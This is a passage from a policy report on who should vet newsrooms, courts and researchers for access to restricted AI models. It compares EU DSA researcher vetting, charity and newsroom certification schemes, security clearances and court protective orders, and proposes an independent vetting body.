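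Any group that sues for access may get a ruling too late to be useful. GPT-5.6 was limited for 12 days and Fable 5 was offline for about 18. Acosta's case took nine days, which would have been just quick enough, but the Associated Press waited eight weeks for its first order and the *Times* more than three months. A lawsuit would be more useful for getting access to a version with fewer refusals, which may stay restricted for much longer.

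Two changes would make the existing limits easier to use. An AI company could tell a rejected applicant whether the refusal came from the government, unless the law forbade it. The government could publish its criteria and give unclassified reasons in writing, leaving any secret evidence for a judge to read in private. Judges can already do this with disputed records in freedom-of-information cases.

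## Independent bodies that could do the vetting

A body that is neither the AI company nor the executive government could decide which newsrooms, courts and civil-society groups receive a restricted model. The European Union has a system like this for researchers who want internal data from large online platforms. The system has public criteria, deadlines and the power to compel companies, but regulators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026, almost eleven months after it opened. Charities and technology companies run simpler schemes that admit people much faster, though mistakes in those schemes do far less harm.

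### How the EU vets researchers

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers can request these companies' internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. Digital Services Coordinators, the independent regulators that each member state has appointed under the Act, do the vetting. The text of the article, in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, and the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) set out the procedure:

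1. The researchers apply through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base.
2. If they apply at home, that coordinator makes an initial assessment and forwards the application.
3. The coordinator in the platform's country decides, normally within 80 working days, and has to give reasons for a refusal.
4. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" with a date for access, and publishes a summary.
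5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
6. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails.
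7. The researchers get the data in the way the coordinator has chosen. For sensitive data this may be a secure processing environment, where each researcher has a personal login, the operator logs all access, and the data stay on the operator's machines.

The rules on objections and withdrawal are better for users than AI companies' current terms. Commercial considerations may change how a platform provides data, but they do not automatically justify a refusal. A coordinator must investigate and let the researcher respond before ending their access, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can withdraw access on their own authority.

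### Who qualifies

Applicants must meet seven conditions. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, show that they need it, use it to study systemic risks or companies' efforts to reduce them, and publish their results free of charge. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, says in *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers, that disclosing a commercial interest is not enough. Ireland's view matters most because most of the big platforms have their EU base there.

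The affiliation rule excludes most accountability institutions. It uses EU copyright law's definition of a research organisation, which covers universities and other bodies whose main goal is scientific research and which are non-profit or have a public-interest mission. Coimisiún na Meán accepts that this may include civil-society organisations that do scientific research. A journalist would need to join one of these organisations, and a court would not qualify.

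The research organisation can be anywhere in the world, so the Citizen Lab in Toronto would pass this part of the test. But a university under political pressure, in Russia for example, could also pass. Van de Kerkhof (2025) points out in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* that it is unclear whether coordinators would have sufficient grounds to refuse such a university.

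Researchers without an affiliation can request only data that is already publicly accessible, such as public posts, and they apply directly to the platform. According to media scholar Axel Bruns's blog, Snurblog, X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. The Global Disinformation Index (2026), a group that rates news sites, reports that Meta rejected one application in December 2024, arguing that a detection tool built on its data would be a derivative work, which its terms prohibit.

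In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access under Article 40*, the decision made clear that a platform cannot refuse a researcher public data solely because the researcher has no affiliation.

Even so, the route that companies control has given researchers more access so far. The DSA 40 Collaboratory, a project that tracks applications, had recorded 20 acceptances and 14 rejections by April 2026, according to the Global Disinformation Index. All 20 acceptances must have been for public data, because no coordinator had yet approved a request for anything else. Public data is less sensitive, so the two routes are not directly comparable, but an independent vetting body is of little use to applicants unless it approves some of them.

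### The first year of applications

The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported a Commission official as saying at the time that no researcher had obtained access but that regulators were getting closer to granting it. Coordinators had still not approved any applications when Katrin Weller, of the German social-science institute GESIS, gave a talk on the system in September, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). There has been no public sign of an approval since.

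In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi explain what went wrong with their request for TikTok data on paid political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish coordinator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days.

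The application failed five of the seven conditions, even though two of the team's three members had taken part in a pilot of the system. The team had not proved its affiliation or its independence from commercial interests, shown that it could keep the data secure, justified the data and time periods it wanted, or explained what it could publish without exposing personal information. All three members worked at universities, but they failed the affiliation test because their documents were in the wrong language. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* now tells applicants to use English or Irish.

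Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application is a legal procedure, unlike a grant proposal, and that researchers need their university's lawyers, data-protection officer and security staff from the start. They still defend the high burden of proof because the data are so sensitive. A charity with four employees could hardly meet that burden. A vetting body for AI access could help such applicants by checking their paperwork in the first few days and asking for a translation or a missing certificate.

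The delays could get longer once coordinators start approving applications. Van de Kerkhof puts the stages at 150 working days in total, excluding up to 25 more for requesting mediation and appointing a mediator. With these, the longest ordinary case would take about 33 weeks, or longer if the coordinator extends the first stage. Anthropic released four versions of Mythos in about the same time.

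The approval is also narrow. Coimisiún na Meán requires a separate application for each platform, and another if someone new joins the team. Researchers can't show the data to peer reviewers or reuse it for a second project. These restrictions are reasonable for millions of people's private records, but a newsroom would have to reapply often as reporters change jobs and stories change direction.

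Nobody appears to have tested the later stages, because there is no sign that any platform has received a reasoned request. Van de Kerkhof doubts that researchers or coordinators could verify a platform's objections, since only the platform knows exactly what data it holds. An AI company would have a similar advantage if it said it could not provide a model safely. The law firm Matheson says in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a platform may have to go to the Irish courts quickly if it thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data. Matheson expects case law to develop soon.

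### What ChatGPT's designation changes

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT can answer questions by searching the web (Xinhua, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements*, 2026). OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation (Southern, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, 2026).

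Article 40 applies to every provider of a designated search engine, so vetted researchers should be able to request OpenAI's internal data once the duties take effect. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so Coimisiún na Meán would presumably decide on the requests. The Commission's rules give examples of data that researchers might request, including records of changes to moderation systems and results of tests on new features. A researcher might therefore ask how often ChatGPT refused questions about an election in different languages, or how a new filter changed its answers about vaccines. OpenAI could object if the details would help people get around its safeguards.

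The designation gives nobody a right to use a restricted model, because Article 40 is about data. A laboratory that wants GPT-5.6-Cyber still has to apply to OpenAI, and a court that wants an unreleased model still has nowhere to apply. The Commission has not designated Claude, so Anthropic has no duty to provide data under Article 40. The designation will mostly help researchers who want records of how a widely used AI system behaves. Those records could contain other people's chats, including reporters' conversations about their sources, so the coordinator should allow access to raw chats only when summary figures would not answer the research question.

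### Four other intermediaries

Since 2014 Cloudflare has relied on civil-society partners to help decide which groups deserve free protection through Project Galileo. TechSoup, an American nonprofit, verifies organisations' charitable status for software companies that offer discounts to charities. The Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders launched in 2018, certifies newsrooms that follow a published standard. Social Science One, founded the same year by the American professors Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, tried to give academics data from Facebook.

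| Scheme | Who vets | Main evidence | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU vetted researchers | National regulators | Affiliation, funding, security plan, research proposal | Mostly the state | No approvals by mid-September 2026 |
| Project Galileo | Cloudflare and civil-society partners | The group's work and a partner's view of it | Cloudflare | Easier for groups that a partner already knows |
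| TechSoup | TechSoup and partner charities abroad | Registration documents | Software companies and fees from charities | Excludes unregistered groups |
| Journalism Trust Initiative | Outside auditors | Ownership, editorial rules, handling of errors | Usually the newsroom, sometimes with a subsidy | Little use to freelancers |
| Social Science One | Academic reviewers | Research proposals | Foundations | Facebook delivered the data late and with errors |

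Project Galileo can use a light check because an impostor gains only protection from attacks, at a modest cost to Cloudflare. Early access to a general model with its cyber and biology safeguards in place carries a similarly small risk, so a recommendation from a press-freedom group could be enough for that tier. Project Galileo's partners also work in parallel, so a group that one partner dislikes may get support from another.

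In most countries, an AI company could outsource the routine vetting paperwork to an organization like TechSoup. OpenAI has used Goodstack, a similar commercial service, for its nonprofit discount. These services confirm that a charity exists and is in good standing, but not that it protects its accounts or that it isn't a front for someone else.

A newsroom that wants certification from the Journalism Trust Initiative answers detailed questions about its owners, income and editorial procedures, publishes its answers, and then has an auditor check them. The auditor looks at how the newsroom works, not at whether its stories are right or friendly, which avoids much of the problem that worried the judges in *Branzburg*. Certification can still attract political suspicion. When President Emmanuel Macron backed professional labels for news outlets in November 2025, conservative critics accused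 him of wanting to control information, although he said the state would not award them. When newsrooms pay their own auditors, there is also some of the same conflict of interest as with the factories in Gujarat.

Social Science One is the closest parallel to a voluntary scheme for restricted models. Foundations paid for the research, outside academics reviewed the proposals, and Facebook had no veto over what researchers published. Facebook announced its support in April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The first research teams were chosen a year later, but they did not get the main dataset until February 2020, after Facebook spent months adding privacy protections and the funders threatened to leave. In 2021 Facebook admitted that the data had left out about half of its American users. The reviewers could choose researchers without Facebook's approval, but they could neither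 make Facebook release the data nor check what it released.

### Safe harbours and outside appeals

Some researchers already have an account with an AI company but may lose it if they test the model's safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues (March 2024), proposes that companies make two promises to protect them. Under a legal safe harbour, the company agrees not to sue people who test its models in good faith and report problems responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it also agrees not to suspend their accounts for that work. The paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vet the researchers, and that suspended researchers should be able to appeal.

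Companies have adopted these ideas only in part. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Other developers' promises mostly covered conventional security research, such as finding a flaw in a website. AI companies also pay people to find weaknesses in their safeguards, but they often control who takes part and what becomes public. For example, OpenAI offered $25,000 in August 2025 for a prompt that defeated GPT-5's biology safeguards, but it selected the participants and made them sign non-disclosure agreements. No leading AI company appears to have let an outside body decide appeals against account suspensions.

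A safe harbour would help a reporter whose questions about a hospital hack look like an attack, because the company would have to consider the reporter's purpose before closing the account. It would not make the model answer more of the reporter's questions. It also can't protect anyone from prosecutors, because the company's promise doesn't bind them.

Another part of the DSA shows how outside appeals could work. If a platform removes a user's post, the user can take the dispute to a private body certified by a coordinator. The user chooses among several bodies and pays little or nothing, while the platform usually pays the fee. The decisions don't bind the platform, which is a weakness. A body that earns a fee for each case also has a reason to please the users who choose it, so an AI appeals body would do better with a fixed budget.

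### A body for restricted AI models

The next table sets out one possible design for early access to general models and for access to versions that refuse fewer cyber requests. It leaves out biology because few overseers need biology capabilities.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Members | Nine, for single six-year terms: two each from press councils, civil-society networks, judges' associations and security researchers' groups, and one from AI companies |
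| Funding | AI companies with restricted models pay five years in advance into a trust and cannot take the money back |
| Criteria | For early access, a public record of accountability work; for fewer cyber refusals, forensic skill and a security check as well |
| Approval | Covers an organisation for two years; it can change its named users |
| Deadlines | Ten working days for early access, 20 for cyber |
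| Company objections | Within five working days, on security grounds only, with a safer alternative |
| Refusals | Written reasons and one appeal to a second body |

The body would tell the AI company who had qualified and which security conditions they had met, but not what they were investigating. The company would keep its filters, its monitoring and the power to suspend an account immediately in an emergency. The body would then have three working days to decide whether the suspension should continue.

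The cost looks manageable. If 500 organisations applied each year and each application took eight hours, the body would need 4,000 hours of staff time. Adding 50 security checks at 40 hours each would bring the total to 6,000 hours, or about four full-time employees. These figures are guesses, but even a budget several times larger would be small for companies that offered up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing's partners.

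#### How many bodies

Several bodies in parallel would make it harder for one hostile committee to exclude a critic, but would also give impostors more chances. Take the earlier example of 980 genuine applicants and 20 impostors, and a check that rejects 10 per cent of the genuine applicants and 95 per cent of the impostors. Suppose that everyone who fails tries again elsewhere and the bodies make their mistakes independently.

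| Bodies an applicant can try | Genuine applicants turned away | Impostors admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98 | 1 |
| Two | About 10 | About 2 |
| Three | About 1 | About 3 |

The second body approves 88 genuine applicants whom the first refused, and lets in one extra impostor. The third approves only nine more and lets in about as many extra impostors as the second, so one appeal seems right for most purposes. In practice the second body would help less, because all the bodies may refuse an exile without papers or approve a spy with a genuine passport. The bodies should tell each other when they find a forged document, so that its owner can't simply try again. They shouldn't share ordinary refusals, because knowing about the first refusal would make the second decision less independent.

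#### Capture and delay

No group in this design appoints a majority, and the companies can't cut the budget after a decision they dislike. Meta similarly put $130 million into a trust in 2019 for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Meta's platforms. But Meta also picked the board's first co-chairs, who helped choose the other members. An AI company should have no say in choosing members beyond its single seat.

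Overseers could capture the body too. Established newspapers might set standards that small rivals can't meet, and members might favour organisations they have worked with. Choosing a three-member panel by lot for each case, and excluding anyone connected to the applicant, would reduce favouritism. The body should also publish its refusal rates for freelancers, small groups and large organisations, because a bias against newcomers would be hard to see in any single decision.

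Delay matters most for early access. If the government gets a model 30 days before its general release, a newsroom that already has approval can use the full period once the company gives it access. A newsroom that applies on the first day and waits ten working days for approval has about 16 days left. Under the EU's 80-working-day timetable, it would still be waiting months after the general release. Approving organisations in advance, rather than approving individual projects, is therefore the most important difference from the EU system.

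If the vetting staff miss a deadline, applicants should get temporary approval for early access, where the extra risk is small, but not for cyber access, where an impostor could benefit just because the staff were busy.

#### Liability

An AI company could still be sued over misuse by an approved laboratory it had not chosen. A law could protect a company that followed the body's decision and kept up its monitoring. Without such a law, the trust could buy insurance. At the earlier illustrative rate of $12.5 million of extra harm a year for 500 cyber seats, 40 seats for forensic laboratories would add about $1 million of expected harm a year. An insurer might cover that, but probably not the full cost of a rare disaster.

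AI companies will therefore resist binding decisions on cyber access more than those on early access to general models. The body could start with early access, which needs no new law and little insurance, and take on cyber cases once it has a record that companies and insurers can examine.

#### When a company or government refuses

Social Science One could do little except complain in public when Facebook was late. A vetting body would have more power under a contract in which the company agreed to provide access within five working days of a decision and to pay a fixed penalty, from money set aside in advance, if it didn't. The company could still leave the scheme when the contract ended, so the contract should require a year's notice and protect existing approvals until they expire. A company that wanted to exclude a particular critic would then have to pay the penalty or publicly leave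 the scheme.

A law would bind companies that never volunteered. The EU can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act, but it fined X two years after the Commission opened its case. A newsroom that wants a model for a month benefits from the threat of a fine only if that threat makes the company comply at the start.

No private body could have stopped the June directive against Anthropic, because a government with export controls can override any contract. A second vetting body in another country would not help while the model runs on American servers. But if companies told a vetting body which refusals came from the government, the body could publish how many there were, which would make it harder for officials to quietly cut off critics' access.

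## Security clearances and court protective orders as patterns

Governments and companies already show secrets to outsiders, including lawyers who are suing them. The executive decides who gets a security clearance to see classified information, while a judge uses a protective order to set who may see an opponent's secrets in a lawsuit and on what conditions. Either could serve as a pattern for access to restricted models, but the US government has recently used its control over clearances to punish lawyers whose clients it disliked.

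### How a clearance works

An applicant for an American security clearance needs a sponsor, either a federal agency or a company with classified government work. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most of the investigations, which can take months. An official then weighs the results under 13 guidelines.

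Even with a clearance, a person may see a document only if their work requires it, a condition known as need to know. They read the most sensitive material in guarded rooms without their phones, and they sign a secrecy agreement that generally binds them for life. A leak can lead to ten years in prison for each offence.

A 1995 executive order normally gives applicants who are refused a security clearance written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel, but they generally can't ask a court whether the agency was right. The main precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board that hears federal employees' complaints could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not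 whether Egan was a risk. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one requires a prediction about a person's future behaviour, which people outside the agency are badly placed to make.

Later that year, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court let a former CIA employee argue that the agency had violated the Constitution by dismissing him for being gay, because Congress had not clearly barred such claims. The two decisions left it unclear whether a judge can stop the government from revoking a clearance as a punishment.

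### Lawyers who lost their clearances

On 6 March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the security clearances of everyone at Perkins Coie, a law firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. The order also targeted the firm's government contracts and its access to federal buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Similar orders named Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The firms' lawyer later told an appeals court that the suspensions at Perkins Coie covered lawyers who were about to serve as military reserve officers, The Texas Lawbook reported.

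All four firms sued and won. Judge John Bates found that taking away Jenner & Block's clearances because of its clients violated the First Amendment (Axios' *Trump order hitting ex-Mueller prosecutor's firm is unconstitutional* (2025)). By the last ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), every judge who had considered such an order had blocked it in full. But the courts were slow to protect clearances. Perkins Coie won temporary protection for contracts, hiring and access to buildings within a week, but waited eight weeks for a ruling that covered its clearances.

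According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), the Director of National Intelligence announced on social media that she had revoked the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, and the president then told every agency to end his access in a memorandum of 22 March 2025. The same memorandum named Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026).

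On 23 December 2025, Judge Amir Ali blocked the memorandum as it applied to Zaid. He called the case one of "retribution against a lawyer" (Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance*, 2025). Ali accepted that judges may not second-guess a prediction about whether somebody is a security risk. But he held that they may examine how the government revoked a clearance, and here it had given Zaid no individual process. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, he found that Zaid would probably succeed in showing retaliation and a denial of due process. The government said it would obey, but did not rule out that intelligence agencies might try to revoke the clearance again (Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*).

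The government appealed against all five rulings. In Zaid's case, it argued that the Constitution leaves access to secrets to the executive, without court review, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026). Three appeals judges heard the cases on 14 May 2026. Two asked whether a president could then deny access to a group because he disliked it, or because of its racial make-up. The third, Neomi Rao, questioned whether precedent leaves courts any room to decide on clearances. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) quotes a lawyer who thought the clearance provisions were among the government's best chances of a partial win. The law firms' cases were still on appeal in early November, according to Michaels's *Will the Big Cowering Law Firms Now Stand Up to Trump*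 (2026).

The orders also affected firms that never lost a clearance. Nine other large firms together promised $940 million in free legal work to avoid orders of their own. Masnick (2026), in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, cites reporting that the biggest firms are mostly absent from lawsuits against the administration's policies. Those firms may have had other reasons to stay away, and the orders threatened far more than clearances, so it is hard to say how much the clearances alone mattered.

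An AI company should therefore not make a government clearance a condition of access for newsrooms or campaign groups. Officials might argue that *Egan* protects their decisions about trusted partners for unreleased models. That argument seems weaker for a commercial product, because *Egan* rests largely on the president's authority over the government's own secrets. But judges have often deferred to the executive on security, and a rejected newspaper would probably not have a signed order stating the president's reasons, as the law firms did.

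### Judges and members of Congress

Members of Congress and federal judges can see classified information without a clearance. They hold their posts under the Constitution, and if they needed the executive's approval, a president could keep an opponent off the intelligence committee or decide which judges could hear a case about secret surveillance. Members of the House take an oath of secrecy instead of getting a clearance. The executive still has considerable control over which documents it sends to Congress.

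Under security rules that the Chief Justice issued for criminal cases, a judge's clerk who handles secret evidence must have a security clearance, although the judge and jurors need not. This gives the executive branch, which grants clearances, indirect influence, because a judge with 2,000 technical pages to read depends on the clerk.

The same arrangement would work for courts that want restricted models. An AI company could accept judicial office as sufficient proof of eligibility and check only that the account is secure. But a judge would probably need an expert to analyze spyware, and the judge's own exemption would be of little use if the government could veto that expert.

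### How protective orders work

In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including trade secrets. The two sides usually negotiate a protective order, and a judge approves it or settles what they can't agree on. The order sorts material into tiers. Employees of the opposing company can often read documents marked "confidential". Only its outside lawyers and approved experts can read those marked "attorneys' eyes only", so its executives may never see the evidence that decides their case.

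Under a court protective order, the opposing side does much of the vetting. A side that wants to show its opponent's secrets to an expert typically gives the opponent the expert's name, employer and recent clients. The opponent then has a week or two to object, for example because the expert works for a competitor, and the judge rules on any objection. Each expert signs a personal undertaking to obey the order. Anyone who breaks it may have to pay the other side's costs, and for serious violations the judge can impose fines or jail for contempt.

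The model protective order that federal judges in northern California use for patent cases gives source code its own tier and requires it to be kept on a computer without internet access in a secured room. Visitors can't copy the code to a device, but they can take notes and ask for paper copies of the parts they reasonably need.

Newspapers have had to obey such orders too. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), a religious group that was suing the paper for libel had to hand over information about its donors and members. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order that stopped the *Times* from publishing that information, but the paper could still print the same facts if it learned them from another source. That distinction would be useful in a contract for a restricted model, because a newsroom could promise to keep certain technical details secret and still publish what its own reporting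 uncovers.

### Inspecting OpenAI's training data

The *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, which also produced the orders about users' chat logs, shows what can go wrong when one side controls the systems the other must use to inspect evidence. The newspapers wanted to know which of their articles OpenAI had used to train its models. OpenAI let their lawyers and experts search the training data on two virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger system). In a parallel case brought by book authors, inspectors had to visit a secured room in San Francisco and use a computer with no internet connection.

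The newspapers' team spent more than 150 hours on the search in the first weeks of November 2024. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the team's programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the original folder structure and file names, and the newspapers told the court that they could not use the recovered results to show where their articles had been used. They had to redo about a week's work. The newspapers had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the newspapers had requested, and denied that any files had been lost.

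Whoever was at fault, the newspapers' work was on a computer that only their opponent could repair. A court's expert who used Mythos on Anthropic's servers to examine a phone would be in a similar position if Anthropic later became a party to the case. A neutral host should keep the expert's results, with a backup that neither side can alter.

### Lawyers and secret evidence

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 deals with defendants who could threaten to reveal secrets at trial unless prosecutors drop the charges. The defence must say in advance which secrets it intends to use, and a judge then decides in a closed hearing whether they are relevant. Prosecutors may offer a summary in place of the secrets, but it must give the defendant substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If the judge rejects the summary and the government still won't reveal the evidence, the judge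 can dismiss the charges. Defence lawyers normally need a clearance, and their clients often can't see what the lawyers see.

Lawyers for detainees at Guantánamo Bay needed clearances to see secret evidence when they challenged the detentions in federal court. They worked with this evidence at a secure site near Washington, where their notes from client meetings were also sent. The privilege team, a group of officials who were not working on the cases, reviewed any notes the lawyers wanted to take out. In 2012 the government tried to replace the judges' rules with its own for detainees who no longer had an active case. The new rules would have let the military decide whether these detainees' lawyers could keep visiting. Chief Judge Royce Lamberth refused because the detainees would have needed permission from the executive branch, which was holding them, to see a lawyer.

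The court that supervises US intelligence surveillance usually hears only from the government. Since 2015, Congress has required it to keep a list of at least five outside experts who can act as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court, in cases that raise important new legal questions. The judges choose the experts, but the executive branch must find them eligible for access to classified information. An amicus can question the government's reading of the law but does not represent the person under surveillance.

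Britain's special advocates come closer to representing the excluded person. Parliament created the role in 1997 for deportation cases that involve secret intelligence, and extended it to ordinary civil cases in 2013. The advocate is a security-cleared barrister who can challenge the secret evidence in a closed hearing. After reading it, the advocate generally can't speak to the person about the case without the court's permission, even to ask whether they have an alibi for a date in the secret file. The Attorney General, a member of the government, appoints the advocates.

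The table compares the six systems. It simplifies them, since the details vary between courts and agencies.

| Step | Security clearance | Civil protective order | Secret evidence in US trials | Guantánamo lawyers | Surveillance court's amici | UK special advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A sponsor, for a named person | Either side in the lawsuit | The defence | The detainee's lawyer | Nobody; judges pick candidates | Barristers apply to join a panel |
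| Who investigates | Mostly a defence agency | The opposing side | The executive | The executive | The executive | The government |
| Who decides | The agency | A judge | The executive on clearances; a judge on evidence | The executive on clearances; a judge on access | Judges choose; the executive clears | The Attorney General appoints; a judge controls disclosure |
| What they see | Files their work requires | An opponent's relevant secrets | Relevant evidence, or a summary | Evidence about the client | The government's application | The closed evidence |
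| Where | Approved secure sites | Law offices; an isolated computer for code | A secure room | A secure site near Washington | Secure premises | Secure premises |
| Penalty for a leak | Loss of clearance; prison | Costs; contempt | Contempt; prison | Loss of access; contempt; prison | Loss of clearance; prison | Contempt; prison |
| Who hears an appeal | An agency panel; the role of courts is in dispute | A higher court | A higher court, on the judge's rulings | A higher court, on the judge's rulings | No special route for a rejected candidate | A higher court, on the judge's rulings |

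In most of these systems, the executive decides which lawyers can read the evidence, even though a judge controls it. The civil protective order is the only one of the six that requires no government vetting.

### Leaks under these systems

About 4 million Americans were eligible for access to classified information in 2019, and very few are known to have leaked any. But one person can take a great deal. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists a huge collection of National Security Agency files. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Air National Guard, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group and was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2024. Both had passed background checks. Limits on how much one user can extract would have helped more than stricter checks.

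Vetting files can also leak. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, including details of their relatives and finances. A foreign government might value a list of exiled journalists more than the AI model itself, so any body that vets them for access should collect as little information as possible and delete it soon after the decision.

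Breaches of protective orders are often accidents. In Apple's patent case against Samsung, the law firm Quinn Emanuel sent Samsung an expert report without blacking out all the terms of Apple's licences, and dozens of Samsung employees had access to it. The judge found no deliberate leak but made the firm reimburse Apple and Nokia more than $2 million in legal costs.

In 2006, an expert witness deliberately breached a protective order in lawsuits over Zyprexa, an antipsychotic drug made by Eli Lilly. The witness, a doctor named David Egilman, arranged for confidential company documents to reach a lawyer in an unrelated case and a *New York Times* reporter. The *Times* reported that Lilly had played down the drug's links to weight gain and high blood sugar. A judge found that the three men had conspired to evade the order, and Egilman later paid Lilly $100,000. Readers learned something important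 about a widely used medicine, so the case is also an argument against letting a company mark too much as secret.

There appears to be no public record of a leak by a special advocate or a surveillance-court amicus. If 50 special advocates had been serving at any time over the past 25 years, about six would have had an incident at the 0.5 per cent yearly rate assumed earlier for seats in an AI programme. The true rate among these few lawyers, whose careers depend on keeping secrets, is therefore probably lower, unless some leaks went unnoticed. It would be unwise to expect the same of 500 reporters and campaigners who have to protect a login every day.

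### Reading a file and using a model

Secret files cause harm when somebody reveals their contents, and withdrawing a lawyer's clearance can't make the lawyer forget what they have read. A restricted model can cause new harm each time somebody uses it, so the company providing it has to keep monitoring users after approving them. But the company can also prevent most future harm by closing a user's account.

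Supervised rooms suit reading better than daily work. A room with ten terminals, open eight hours a day for 250 days a year, provides 20,000 terminal-hours. If analysing a phone takes 40 hours, the room could handle 500 phones a year. But 500 reporters who each used the model for an hour every working day would need 125,000 hours, or more than six such rooms. Most of them would also live too far away to use a room daily.

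An AI user's prompts could reveal a source to whoever watches the room, whereas visitors to a reading room bring few secrets of their own. Guantánamo lawyers had reason to worry about such monitoring after it emerged in 2013 that devices resembling smoke detectors in rooms where they met clients contained microphones, though officials denied listening to the meetings. For AI work, the supervisor should be able to check, without reading the rest of the screen, that nobody removes attack code.

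### Journalists and promises of secrecy

Reporters rarely seek clearances, partly because of the agreements they would have to sign. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without the review his agency contract required. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his earnings from the book, although the government did not claim in the case that the book revealed classified information. A reporter who accepted a similar duty in exchange for access to an AI model might have to show officials every story about AI before publication.

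Journalists do accept narrower limits. Canadian reporters read the federal budget in a locked room hours before the finance minister presents it, and can't send anything out until then. American reporters who travelled with troops in Iraq in 2003 agreed not to publish certain facts, such as details of future operations. In both cases, the reporters knew beforehand what they had to withhold, and usually for how long.

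An agreement for a restricted model could follow that pattern. A newsroom might promise not to publish working attack code, and to withhold the details of an unfixed flaw for up to 90 days while the software's maker repairs it. The promise would not cover the model's mistakes, the AI company's conduct or the government's use of AI. Nobody outside the newsroom would review the article before publication. If the AI company thought the newsroom had broken its promise, it would complain afterwards to the body that approved the access.

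### What could carry over

The next table applies five elements of the older systems to three possible users. For the laboratory and the newsroom, an independent intermediary, like the vetting body outlined earlier, would take the judge's place.

| Element | Court-appointed expert | Spyware laboratory | Newsroom with early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for one case | Yes, until the judge ends it | No; standing permission for one class of task | No, because stories change |
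| Supervised room | Yes, with a neutral host | Only for rebuilding dangerous exploits | No |
| Personal undertaking | To the judge | To the intermediary | To the intermediary, on security and attack code only |
| Penalty | Costs or contempt | Suspension; a fixed payment for serious breaches | Loss of that person's seat |
| Neutral decision-maker | The judge | The intermediary | The intermediary |

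Personal undertakings suit AI access because each account already belongs to a named person. They also make it possible to punish a careless reporter without cutting off everyone at the newspaper. A prison sentence for a breach would be a mistake because it would give prosecutors a new way to threaten reporters. Ordinary criminal law already covers anyone who uses a model to attack a hospital.

Only a court can hold someone in contempt, but federal judges only decide particular disputes. A judge can choose an expert, set conditions and hear complaints while a lawsuit lasts, but can't run a permanent access programme for laboratories and newsrooms.

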